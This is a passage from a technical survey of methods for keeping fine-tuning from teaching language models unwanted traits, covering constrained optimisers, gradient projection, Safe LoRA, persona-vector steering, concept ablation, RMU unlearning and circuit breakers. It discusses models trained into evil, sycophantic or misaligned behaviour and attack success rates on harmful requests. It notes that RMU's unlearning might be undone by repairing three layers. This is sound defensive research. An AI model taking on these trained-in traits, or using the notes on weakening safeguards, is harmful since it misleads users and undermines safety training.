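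A limit on step size also affects which direction is best. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes several optimisers, with their running averages removed, as the same procedure with different measures of size. Each takes the step that, to a first approximation, lowers the loss most among all steps of a given size. Measuring size as ordinary length gives SGD's direction, while measuring it as the largest change in any single weight gives Adam's, in which every weight moves equally far.

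The natural gradient measures size by the KL divergence between the old and new models, using the Fisher approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ for a small step Δ. The step that lowers the loss most while keeping this divergence at or below δ is

Δ = −√(2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g.

In the three-weight model, the natural gradient corrects for the two routes to pirate speech. When it moves a by 0.1, it moves b and c by only 0.05 each, so both outputs reach 0.1. Raising b and lowering c by the same amount has no effect, so F has no inverse and many steps are equally good; this is the shortest of them. Pirate speech no longer rises faster than the other output, but it still ends at 1.

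TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which John Schulman and co-authors introduced in 2015, applies this idea to reinforcement learning. It looks for the largest expected improvement in reward within a fixed KL divergence of the current model. It approximates the natural-gradient step, then shortens it if the measured divergence is too large.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from 2017, replaces the KL limit with a formula that is easier to compute. Let ρ be a token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and let A measure how much better than expected the answer was. PPO maximises the average of

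min[ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ξ, 1 + ξ) · A],

where clip restricts ρ to the given range. With ξ = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.10 in a good answer gains nothing from rising above 0.12, so its gradient becomes zero there. In a bad answer, the gradient disappears once the probability falls below 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't enforce a limit, since updates from other tokens can still push the probability past it.

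The limit is relative to a token's probability at the start of each round of training, so rare tokens can gain little probability in a single round. Each new round samples answers from the updated model and applies the limit to that model's probabilities, so small gains compound. A token that starts at a probability of 0.001 and gains 20% in every round exceeds 0.5 after 35 rounds.

### Muon

Muon uses the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can lengthen an input vector. The singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ splits the gradient of a weight matrix into directions with different strengths, the singular values σᵢ. Muon keeps the directions and makes their strengths equal:

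ΔW = −η · UVᵀ.

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains why this is the best step under a spectral-norm limit. A step D changes the loss by about ⟨G, D⟩, which equals Σ σᵢ · uᵢᵀDvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are columns of U and V. If D's spectral norm is at most 1, each uᵢᵀDvᵢ is at least −1. Setting D = −UVᵀ makes them all −1, so no other step of that size lowers the loss more.

Muon applies this to a running average of gradients and approximates UVᵀ. The version in *Muon-OGD* (2026) replaces X with 3/2 · X − ½ · XXᵀX five times. Each repetition changes every singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over the first four.

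Muon therefore undoes partial reductions, much as Adam does. Suppose a gradient has two equally strong directions and a method scales one down to a tenth. The exact formula gives both a strength of 1, and five rounds of the approximation bring the weaker one back to about 0.66. Only a direction with a strength of exactly zero stays out of the update.

Muon's appeal is its speed. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cites a study in which Muon matched AdamW with roughly 52% of the training compute, but warns against expecting every implementation to halve the compute. The spectral norm of a weight update ΔW also limits how much one step can affect a layer. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* explains that, for an input of length 1, the layer's output changes by at most this norm.

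### Fixing the size of the weights

Small steps can still add up to large weights. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 therefore keep the weights on a manifold, a curved surface such as a sphere, throughout training. Thinking Machines begins with a weight vector w of length 1:

1. Remove the part of the gradient that points along w, which would only change its length.
2. Rescale what remains to length η and subtract it from w.
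3. Divide the result by √(1 + η²), which brings its length back to 1.

For matrices, the company proposes manifold Muon, which keeps every singular value at 1 and limits the spectral norm of each step. A small image classifier trained with manifold Muon was more accurate than one trained with AdamW, but each step took longer because it required solving a separate optimisation problem. *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (2026) solves that problem with a formula instead of a search.

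Xie and colleagues' spectral sphere method fixes only the largest singular value, so the others can vary below it. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12% fewer steps and the spectral sphere method in 19% fewer, even though they had tuned the learning rate for AdamW. But each step of the spectral sphere method took 11.45% longer than a Muon step. Multiplying steps by time per step gives about 90% of AdamW's training time for Muon and 92% for the spectral sphere method, so the advantage over Muon disappears. A faster variant, which only rescales the weights before each Muon step, added 1% to the step time and scored almost as well on benchmarks (averaging 56.19, compared with 56.35 for the full method and 55.26 for Muon).

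An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, found that constraining the weights gave small but consistent gains over Muon in models of 240 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In the largest, fixing the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 12.99 to 12.85. Weight decay became unnecessary, since adding it changed the loss by at most 0.001.

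Storing the weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format, made the difference much larger. BF16 can unintentionally limit updates because it rounds away any change smaller than a threshold between 1/510 and 1/256 of the weight. Muon's weights grew until many updates fell below this threshold, and its final loss rose by 1.15 in the 240-million-parameter model and 0.94 in a 600-million-parameter one. With a fixed Frobenius norm, the increase was about 0.02 in both.

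Choosing a manifold involves trading compute against control. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) fixes the Frobenius norm partly because rescaling an N-by-N matrix to a fixed norm takes about N² operations, while an exact spectral projection takes about N³. The right constraint may also differ between layers. In *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, GPT-2 gave the best result with one manifold for the attention layers and another for the other layers, but training diverged when the two were swapped.

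Xie's and An's teams were interested in speed and stability. A fixed norm applies whether the behaviour being learned is wanted or unwanted, so there's little reason to expect it to separate the two.

### Limits on direction

The simplest way to limit the direction of an update is to freeze some layers and train the rest. This fails if training the remaining layers can still produce the unwanted behaviour, as training c can when b is frozen.

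LoRA restricts the change in a weight matrix W to a product BA of low rank. Any input x for which Ax = 0 then gives the same output as before, because

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax) = Wx.

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and a LoRA rank of 8, the inputs whose outputs the update leaves unchanged fill a space of at least 4,088 dimensions. Training can still change the model a lot through the remaining eight directions, because it chooses the ones that lower the loss. Grant and colleagues' evil model, for example, learned its trait through LoRA. A few directions can be enough because the gradient of a weight matrix from a single token has a rank of only 1, since it is the product of two vectors, the activation gradient at the layer's output and the layer's input.

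In null-space projection, the developer chooses the protected inputs. Let the columns of X be the inputs that a layer receives on data whose outputs should stay the same. Let P be the matrix that removes every component along those columns, so that PX = 0. The developer replaces the update ΔW with ΔW · P, and the outputs on the protected inputs don't change:

(W + ΔW · P)X = WX + ΔW · (PX) = WX.

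For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the protected input is (1, 1). The update (2, 0) would raise the output on this input by 2. Projection turns the update into (1, −1). The projected update doesn't change the output on (1, 1), but it still raises the output on (1, 0) by 1.

If every layer with trainable weights follows this rule, the whole network gives the same answers on the protected data, because each layer's output on that data is unchanged. But a layer with 4,096 inputs has no free directions left once the protected data contain 4,096 independent input vectors, and every token supplies one. Practical methods therefore protect only the strongest directions, so the network's answers on the protected data stay only approximately the same.

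Orthogonal gradient projection instead removes any component of the update that lies along the parameter gradients of the protected outputs, so those outputs stay the same to a first approximation. In the three-weight model, the gradient of output 2 with respect to the weights is (0, 1, 1). Protecting output 2 changes the update from (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0, 0), and the model learns arithmetic without pirate speech. Output 2 stays exactly the same here because the outputs are sums of weights. In a real network, the error grows with the step size, and gradients stored from an earlier model become outdated.

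### Projecting before or after the optimiser

Under plain SGD, projecting the gradient has the same effect as projecting the update, since one is a constant multiple of the other. Adam can undo a projection of the gradient, as in the earlier example with a safety gradient, because it scales each weight's gradient separately. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows that the resulting error depends on how uneven this scaling is and would disappear if the scaling were uniform.

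Muon preserves null-space projection if the protected inputs stay the same throughout training. It rescales a gradient's directions without adding new ones, so any direction the projection removed stays at zero. *Muon-OGD* combines Muon with orthogonal projection for models that learn tasks in sequence.

With Adam, the safe choice is to project last, after the optimiser has rescaled the step. Zhu and colleagues show why with two tasks whose gradients are (2, −1) and (0, 3). A step along the negative of their average, (−1, −1), lowers both losses. If Adam shrinks the first component to a tenth of its size, the step becomes (−0.1, −1). Its inner product with the first gradient is then 0.8, so the first loss rises.

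Their method lets AdamW compute its update from the ordinary mixed gradient, then checks the inner product of that update with each task's gradient. If any is positive, it makes the smallest correction that brings them all to zero or below. For a single violated constraint, the correction is

Δ ← Δ − (⟨g, Δ⟩ / ‖g‖²) · g.

In the example, this gives (−0.42, −0.84), which leaves the first loss unchanged to a first approximation and lowers the second.

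They used the method to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a medical model and a general one. Checking the gradient and checking the update led to different verdicts in 9.99% of the 1,391 steps that involved both subjects. In 1.65% of steps, the gradient looked harmless but the update was harmful. In the other 8.34%, the gradient looked harmful but AdamW's update was harmless, so correcting the gradient would have been unnecessary. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks.

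| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 59.13 |
| Gradient clipping | 59.04 |
| Projection before AdamW | 59.00 |
| Skipping harmful updates | 59.15 |
| Adjusting the weights of the two subjects | 59.56 |
| Projection after AdamW | 60.03 |

About two thirds of the difference between the two kinds of projection comes from one benchmark, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the evidence is modest. Adjusting the subjects' weights achieved almost half the gain of projecting the update, which fits the earlier finding that weighted sums are hard to beat. In a second experiment with mathematics, code and instruction following, projecting the update again did better than projecting the gradient, scoring 32.67 against 31.63.

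Adam's running averages can mix gradients that a developer wants to keep apart, even when a projection is correct at every step. To avoid this, Glarou and Jaggi used separate optimiser histories for suppression and ordinary pretraining.

### Safety subspaces

Some methods apply a projection only once, after fine-tuning has finished. The best known is Safe LoRA, which Hsu and co-authors introduced in 2024. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes how it works. The developer subtracts the weights of an unaligned version of the model from those of its safety-trained version:

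V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned).

The directions in V define a "safety subspace". For each layer, the method projects the LoRA update onto this subspace and measures the cosine between the original update and its projection. If the cosine is below a threshold, the projection replaces the update.

For example, let the safety subspace be the horizontal axis and let the update be (3, 4). Its projection onto the subspace is (3, 0), and the cosine between the update and its projection is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the update unchanged, while a threshold of 0.7 replaces it with (3, 0), which removes everything fine-tuning learned along the vertical axis.

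Newer methods are designed to be less abrupt. *CSULoRA* (2026) estimates safety directions for each layer's inputs and outputs and uses them to divide an update into four blocks. It keeps the block that lies within the safety directions for both inputs and outputs, and weakens the other three according to their relative strength. In the example, the vertical component would end up between 0 and 4. AsFT constrains updates during fine-tuning, and SaLoRA is designed to preserve the model's activations on safety prompts.

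Safe LoRA's rule can miss harmful updates because a subspace includes both directions along each axis. For example, the update −V would turn the aligned model back into the unaligned one, but it lies entirely within the safety subspace, so its cosine is 1 and the method leaves it unchanged. The rule can protect a model only if harmful fine-tuning mostly moves the weights in directions outside that subspace. Zhang and colleagues' safety-preserving fine-tuning does almost the opposite by removing the main safety directions from conflicting task gradients.

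Any method that discards part of an update can look safe because the model has learned less, so a fair comparison needs to measure performance on the new task as well as refusals.

### Small changes can still do harm

Limiting how far the weights move may not preserve a model's behavior, because the original model may already be close to behaving differently. If the first word of a refusal has a raw score of 5.1 and the first word of a compliant answer has 5.0, lowering the first score or raising the second by 0.2 can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer follows from the first word. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. One explanation it mentions is that safety training is brittle to begin with.

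A size limit can leave more of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one, as the L2 penalty did when it left arithmetic at 0.5 and pirate speech at 0.67. A hard limit of 0.69 on the length of the weight vector gives the same result. Tightening the limit to 0.16 lowers arithmetic to 0.10 and pirate speech to 0.18, which raises the ratio of pirate speech to arithmetic from 1.3 to 1.8. Given Soligo and co-authors' finding about the size of weight changes, a tight limit on a large model could favour broad misalignment in the same way.

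## Representation: altering activations during training

A single weight rarely corresponds to a recognisable behaviour, so it is hard to limit the weights in a way that blocks only unwanted learning. Directions in a network's activations are often easier to interpret. During training, developers can add the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations, so that the weights don't need to change to produce the trait (preventative steering), or remove that direction, so that the weights can't build on it (concept ablation).

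### Concepts as directions

We can treat a layer's activations at one token, often several thousand numbers, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in this space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) traces the idea to image generators and to a 2017 "sentiment neuron", a single unit that could control the sentiment of generated text. Andy Zou and co-authors popularised the name "representation engineering" for this kind of work in 2023. Ostermann and colleagues don't claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept or layer. Steering only requires some places where moving the activations along a direction changes behaviour predictably.

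The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages:

v = (mean activation on text with the trait) − (mean activation on text without it).

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), v is (2, 0). Whatever the two sets of text have in common cancels out. Any other difference between them, such as length or tone, ends up in v along with the trait.

### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced the method in 2025, using evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts) as their main traits. Grant and colleagues followed their recipe to build a vector for evil:

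1. Ask the model questions likely to bring out the trait, once with a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."
2. Have another model score every answer for evil from 0 to 100. Keep a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. Run the original model on the remaining answers and average its activations over the answer tokens, separately for each layer.
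4. Subtract the average for the helpful answers from the average for the evil ones.

This gives a vector v for each layer. After training, developers can subtract a multiple of v from the activations whenever the model writes an answer. This is easy to reverse because it doesn't change the weights, but anyone who runs the model without the subtraction still gets the unwanted behaviour.

### Preventative steering

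Preventative steering adds the vector instead of subtracting it, and does so only during training:

1. Build v from the model before fine-tuning.
2. In every forward pass, replace the activation h at a chosen layer with h + ε · v, at every token. The constant ε sets the strength.
3. Compute the loss and update the weights as usual, keeping v fixed.
4. Stop adding v when training ends.

In the three-weight model, this means adding e to the activation for output 2 (pirate speech). As with an inoculation prompt, the weights end up producing only the remaining 1 − e, but the developer can set e directly instead of searching for a prompt with the right effect.

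The method can also weaken a trait the model already has. If b + c starts at 1, adding e = 1 raises output 2 from 1 to 2, which is above the target, so training lowers b + c to 0. Grant and colleagues saw a similar effect in a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that they had already fine-tuned to an evil score of 34.3. After more training on evil data with the vector added, the model scored 2.1 without the vector.

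### How well it protects, and what it costs

The strength of the vector matters a great deal. When Grant and colleagues trained the original Qwen model on strongly evil answers, adding the vector after the 20th of its 28 blocks, they got these scores:

| Strength (ε) | Evil score after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

A random vector of the same length as the evil vector at strength 2 left 98% of the trait in place, so the protection doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general.

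Altering activations weakened wanted behaviour about as much as inoculation did. In the same test with evil answers in capital letters, a model trained at a strength of 2 wrote 50.8% of its text in capitals, slightly less than after inoculation with three prompts. Strengths of 3 or more almost completely prevented evil behaviour but also kept the model from writing in capitals.

Results varied widely between traits. At a strength of 3, steering lowered pirate speech in Qwen3-4B from 95.2 to 2.5, but hallucination only from 99.2 to 98.5.

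Hallucination was easier to prevent in another experiment. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, each in 20 phrasings. From the model's point of view, a new fact resembles an invented one, so learning to state new facts can also teach it to make things up. They compared preventative steering with steering at use, choosing strengths that brought hallucination back to its original level:

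| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering at use | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Steering the model during use also substantially lowered its scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering left them unchanged. This is probably because the weights can adapt to a vector added during training, but not to one added afterwards.

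This experiment differs in two obvious ways from the one in which steering failed. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true statements, whereas Grant and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on hallucinated answers. Either difference could explain why only Chen and Arditi were able to prevent hallucination.

Developers often don't know whether their data will teach an unwanted trait, so Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data. The steering barely changed MMLU accuracy and lowered sycophancy and hallucination to about zero. Developers could plausibly use it as a routine precaution, as long as any damage that matters would show up in MMLU accuracy.

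### Effects on refusals

MMLU doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this refusal in three models as the strength of the vector was raised from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for training on hallucinated answers. Its last two columns give the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

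| Model | Hallucination with steering | HarmBench, no steering | HarmBench, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering made the models much safer but left most of their hallucination in place. Most of the safety gain came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. The training data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and the vector offset much of that damage.

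Sycophancy vectors had smaller and less predictable effects. In Llama, the success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench rate didn't change, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength increased, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes.

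Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be noise. The large drops in the table are less likely to be noise, and they suggest that the hallucination vector overlaps with whatever controls refusal in these models.

The overlap between traits can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Grant and colleagues found that an evil vector at a strength of 5 lowered sycophancy after training on sycophantic answers from 94.1 to 59.2, while a sycophancy vector of the same strength lowered evil after training on evil answers only from 91.7 to 81.4.

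### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and co-authors introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Instead of supplying the unwanted concept during training, CAFT removes it:

1. Find candidate directions. One version fine-tunes the model normally, records how its activations have changed, and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these changes vary most. The other uses the features of a sparse autoencoder.
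2. Choose the directions that represent the unwanted concept, judging by the text on which they are most active.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing those directions from its activations in every forward pass.
4. Stop removing them after training.

If the chosen directions are the columns of a matrix V, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the third step replaces h with

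h′ = h − V Vᵀ h.

CAFT differs from gradient projection because it changes what the later layers receive. Suppose the next layer computes z = W h′. Its parameter gradient is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z) · h′ᵀ.

Since h′ has no component along V, neither does this gradient, so SGD leaves the layer's response to the concept unchanged. The backward pass also goes through the projection, so earlier layers receive no direct gradient signal to change their activations along V.

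Deleting the same component only from the activation gradient has the second effect but not the first. The next layer still receives the full activation h, so its weights can learn to respond more strongly to any trace of the concept already in h.

The two methods also give different results in the three-weight model if b doesn't start at 0. Suppose b contributes to output 2 through an early layer, and c contributes after the layer that the developer alters. The table shows the value of output 2 after training, with b's activation restored.

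| Starting value of b | Gradient of b deleted | Activation of b ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

Neither method prevents pirate speech, because c can still learn it. If the gradient is deleted, b still contributes to output 2 and c learns the rest. If the activation is ablated, c has to learn the full target of 1, and b's old contribution is added to that once the ablation is removed. Ablation can therefore make the behaviour stronger than it is in the training data, or act like preventative steering if output 2 was negative before training.

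Ablating output 2 itself would work better, since both routes pass through it. Neither b nor c would receive a gradient, so both would keep their starting values.

In an online discussion, CAFT's developers report testing the two effects separately in a Qwen and a Mistral model. Removing the concept from the activations while letting the gradient through unchanged worked almost as well as full CAFT in one model, but didn't reduce misalignment at all in the other. In the second model, removing only the gradient component recovered most of CAFT's effect. The developers don't know why the dominant effect differs between the models.

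This seems to conflict with the finding by Grant and colleagues that deleting the gradient along an evil vector did almost nothing. One possible reason is that the CAFT team used directions in which fine-tuning had changed the activations, whereas Grant and colleagues used a direction that was derived from prompted answers and that fine-tuning may not need.

### Tests of ablation against gradient projection

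Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that ablation removes too much. A model may use a concept for legitimate parts of a task, and they want to stop fine-tuning from increasing its reliance on the concept without taking the concept away. Their method, GRASP, works on the gradient:

1. Fine-tune the model once with LoRA.
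2. Apply singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix and keep the strongest pair of directions, u for the layer's output and w for its input.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, replacing each gradient matrix G with G − ⟨G, uwᵀ⟩ · uwᵀ.

Researchers don't have to name the unwanted trait first. If every example displays the same trait, their gradients push the weights in the same direction and add up, while the gradients from a complex task spread over many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that if the trait's average push is much stronger than the task's, the strongest direction is close to the trait's. Otherwise, the method might remove part of the task, so they recommend inspecting the directions before blocking them.

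GRASP was tested on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, fine-tuned on the insecure-code data that causes emergent misalignment. The table compares its results with published figures for CAFT. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. Writing insecure code counts as success here, because the aim was to learn the narrow task without the broad misalignment.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new tasks |
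|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Both versions of CAFT reduced misalignment but made the model somewhat worse at the task. The PCA version reduced misalignment much more than the other. The comparison with GRASP is less certain because the CAFT figures come from a separate experiment and because so little misalignment remains (0.5% of 800 answers is only four answers).

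The labelled direction came from the difference between a fine-tuned model's aligned and misaligned answers, much like a persona vector. Blocking it worked for one pass through the data, but most of the misalignment returned in the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the trait along new directions, as McGrath predicted for gradient deletion in general. GRASP showed no such return after three passes, so whether his prediction holds may depend on which direction the developer blocks.

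They also tested a cue unrelated to the task by fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters on financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the posts leaning to the political right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated topics, such as immigration, rose from 33.6% to 47.3%. Ablating GRASP's directions from the activations during training, as CAFT would, lowered this only to 45.9%, while projecting them out of the gradient lowered it to 39.7%. CAFT normally uses directions chosen by people for their meaning, so this doesn't test the original method at its best.

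### Replacing the vector with an adapter

A persona vector adds the same quantity at every token, whether or not the trait would show there. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace it with a LoRA addition whose effect depends on the input. They first train this addition, B₀A₀, on data that show only the unwanted trait, and then freeze it. While a second addition, BA, learns the task, a layer with the original weights W computes

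Wx + B₀A₀x + BAx.

After training, the researchers discard B₀A₀ and keep BA. Because B₀A₀ already supplies the trait, training pushes BA less toward learning it. A random addition of the same size did not protect BA from learning the trait. The data for B₀A₀ can come from an unrelated source, so a developer could reuse B₀A₀ for several tasks.

The adapter can be used even when the original model can't show the unwanted trait. In one experiment, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher it didn't know, to teach it French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the original model use the cipher, but an adapter could learn it from other examples. Models trained with the adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though they never saw an ordinary French word during training. In two similar experiments, the unwanted traits were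 hate speech, which the model refused to write, and sycophancy in a model with no instruction training. The adapters suppressed the unwanted behaviour in all three experiments, and preventative steering did so in two.

Riché and colleagues also added learned gates that control how much of B₀A₀ is applied at each token. Averaged over nine experiments, the version without gates suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the wanted ones than preventative steering. The gated version preserved about as much as preventative steering and suppressed more. A third version, which also gated the task addition, preserved about as much as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed about as much as preventative steering. On average, CAFT had a worse trade-off than the best of these.

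The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking changed between experiments. Riché and colleagues also tested preventative steering at only one strength. Tuning the strength might have narrowed the gap, since it greatly changed the method's effect in Grant and colleagues' results.

### Finding the right direction and keeping it

Most of these methods require the developer to know which trait to look for. Building a persona vector starts with naming the trait, training an inoculation adapter requires examples of it, and CAFT requires someone to recognise it among the candidate directions. Before 2025, for example, a developer fine-tuning a model on insecure code would probably not have thought to build an evil vector first. GRASP is the only method here that doesn't require this knowledge, but it needs a full training run before the real one.

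Even when the trait is known, the vector chosen to suppress it may not work. Grant and colleagues propose a check that takes little compute. They add the vector to the model before training, run the model on the training data, and see whether the activation gradient pushes against the trait. The check correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil. It gave a false positive for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, where the gradient pushed against the trait but steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

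A vector may also become outdated, because developers compute it before training and training changes the model's representations. The return of misalignment in the second pass could be an example. But Grant and colleagues' evil vector kept the trait at a steady level from early in training through three passes. That was a short LoRA run on a few thousand examples, and a longer run would give the representations more time to drift. A developer could recompute the vector during training, but a model under preventative steering may show less and less of the trait when prompted, which would make a new vector harder to build.

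All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, adding the vector could also make the model try the unwanted behaviour more often, as an inoculation prompt could.

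## Representation: training objectives computed from activations

Developers can make the loss depend on a network's activations, so that training moves the activations towards chosen values. This leaves the forward pass unchanged, whereas preventative steering and concept ablation change the activations during the forward pass.

Let h be the activation vector at one layer and h* its target. Adding the penalty (λ/2) · ‖h − h*‖² to the loss adds λ · (h − h*) to the loss gradient with respect to h. The backward pass carries this term to the weights of that layer and the layers below it. The penalty adds nothing to the weight gradients of the layers above, because h does not depend on those weights.

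### Holding features in place

The obvious target is the activation the model had before fine-tuning. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, call their version LDIFS, for ℓ₂ distance in feature space:

L = L(new task) + λ · average over x of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖².

Here x is a fine-tuning example, Φ(x) concatenates the activations from several layers into one long vector, and Φ₀(x) is the same vector from the frozen original model. The first term trains the model on the task, and the second keeps its features close to those of the original. Preserving only the last layer's features did little to reduce forgetting.

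A penalty on weight changes has a similar purpose, but it also applies to changes that don't affect the features. In the three-weight model, LDIFS is the same as the earlier penalty on outputs, so it holds back arithmetic and pirate speech equally.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested LDIFS on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned its image encoder separately on each of ten datasets. To measure forgetting, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features for each of the other datasets, before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those other datasets, in percentage points.

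| Fine-tuning data | No penalty | Weight penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| Traffic signs | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| Handwritten digits | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| House numbers | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| Cars | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |

The feature penalty gave the best result on eight of the ten datasets. It also interfered less with the new task than the weight penalty did. On traffic signs, accuracy was 98.5% without a penalty, 97.8% with the feature penalty and 95.0% with the weight penalty.

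LDIFS compares features only on the fine-tuning images, yet features on other datasets also stayed close to their original values. This is a little surprising, because Luo and colleagues attributed the weakness of KL penalties to measuring divergence only on the current task. A feature vector contains many more numbers than a classifier's output, so penalising changes to it may constrain the network more. Image classification may also be an easier case, since LDIFS failed as a defence against emergent misalignment.

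### Sending hazardous text to a random vector

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that several experiments on filtering and masking used for comparison, treats forget and retain data differently. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its loss has two parts:

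L(forget) = average over forget tokens of ‖h − c · u‖²

L(retain) = average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain).

The vector u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training. The constant c makes the target large, and h₀ is the frozen original model's activation on the same token. The first part pushes activations on hazardous text towards one meaningless point, and the second keeps activations on harmless text where they were.

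For example, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A forget token with the activation (3, 1) gets an activation gradient of (−6, −14), so training raises both numbers. A retain token that starts at (3, 1) gets no gradient at first. Once training on forget data shifts its activation, the second term pulls it back toward (3, 1).

Li and colleagues found that large activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process, so they compute the loss at a single layer and train only that layer and the two before it. The results looked very good in 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU (guessing would give 25%).

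| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

General knowledge dropped only slightly overall, but accuracy fell sharply on ordinary virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the forget data. Accuracy on college biology and computer science was largely maintained. The retain data were Wikipedia text, which does little to help the model separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had collected retain data closer to the forget data but got better results without them, because text that is too similar can reteach the model the knowledge being removed.

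They also tried to recover the removed knowledge. Linear classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. An automated search for adversarial prompts made the original Yi-34B answer a hazardous question in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. That test used one question from each of two subjects.

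Neither attack changes the weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it alters only three layers. The later layers can still use the original activations as before, so an attacker only has to repair those three layers.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target vector with a direction associated with truthfulness in two 7-billion-parameter models. RMU still removed hazardous knowledge, and the models also did better on a test of truthfulness. The choice of target can therefore affect behaviour outside the forget data, so developers have reason to test for side effects even when the target is random.

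### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted the idea to stop models from completing harmful answers. RMU's constant c takes a lot of tuning, so they dropped the random target and trained the new activation to be at right angles to the old one:

L(harmful) = max(0, cos(h, h₀))

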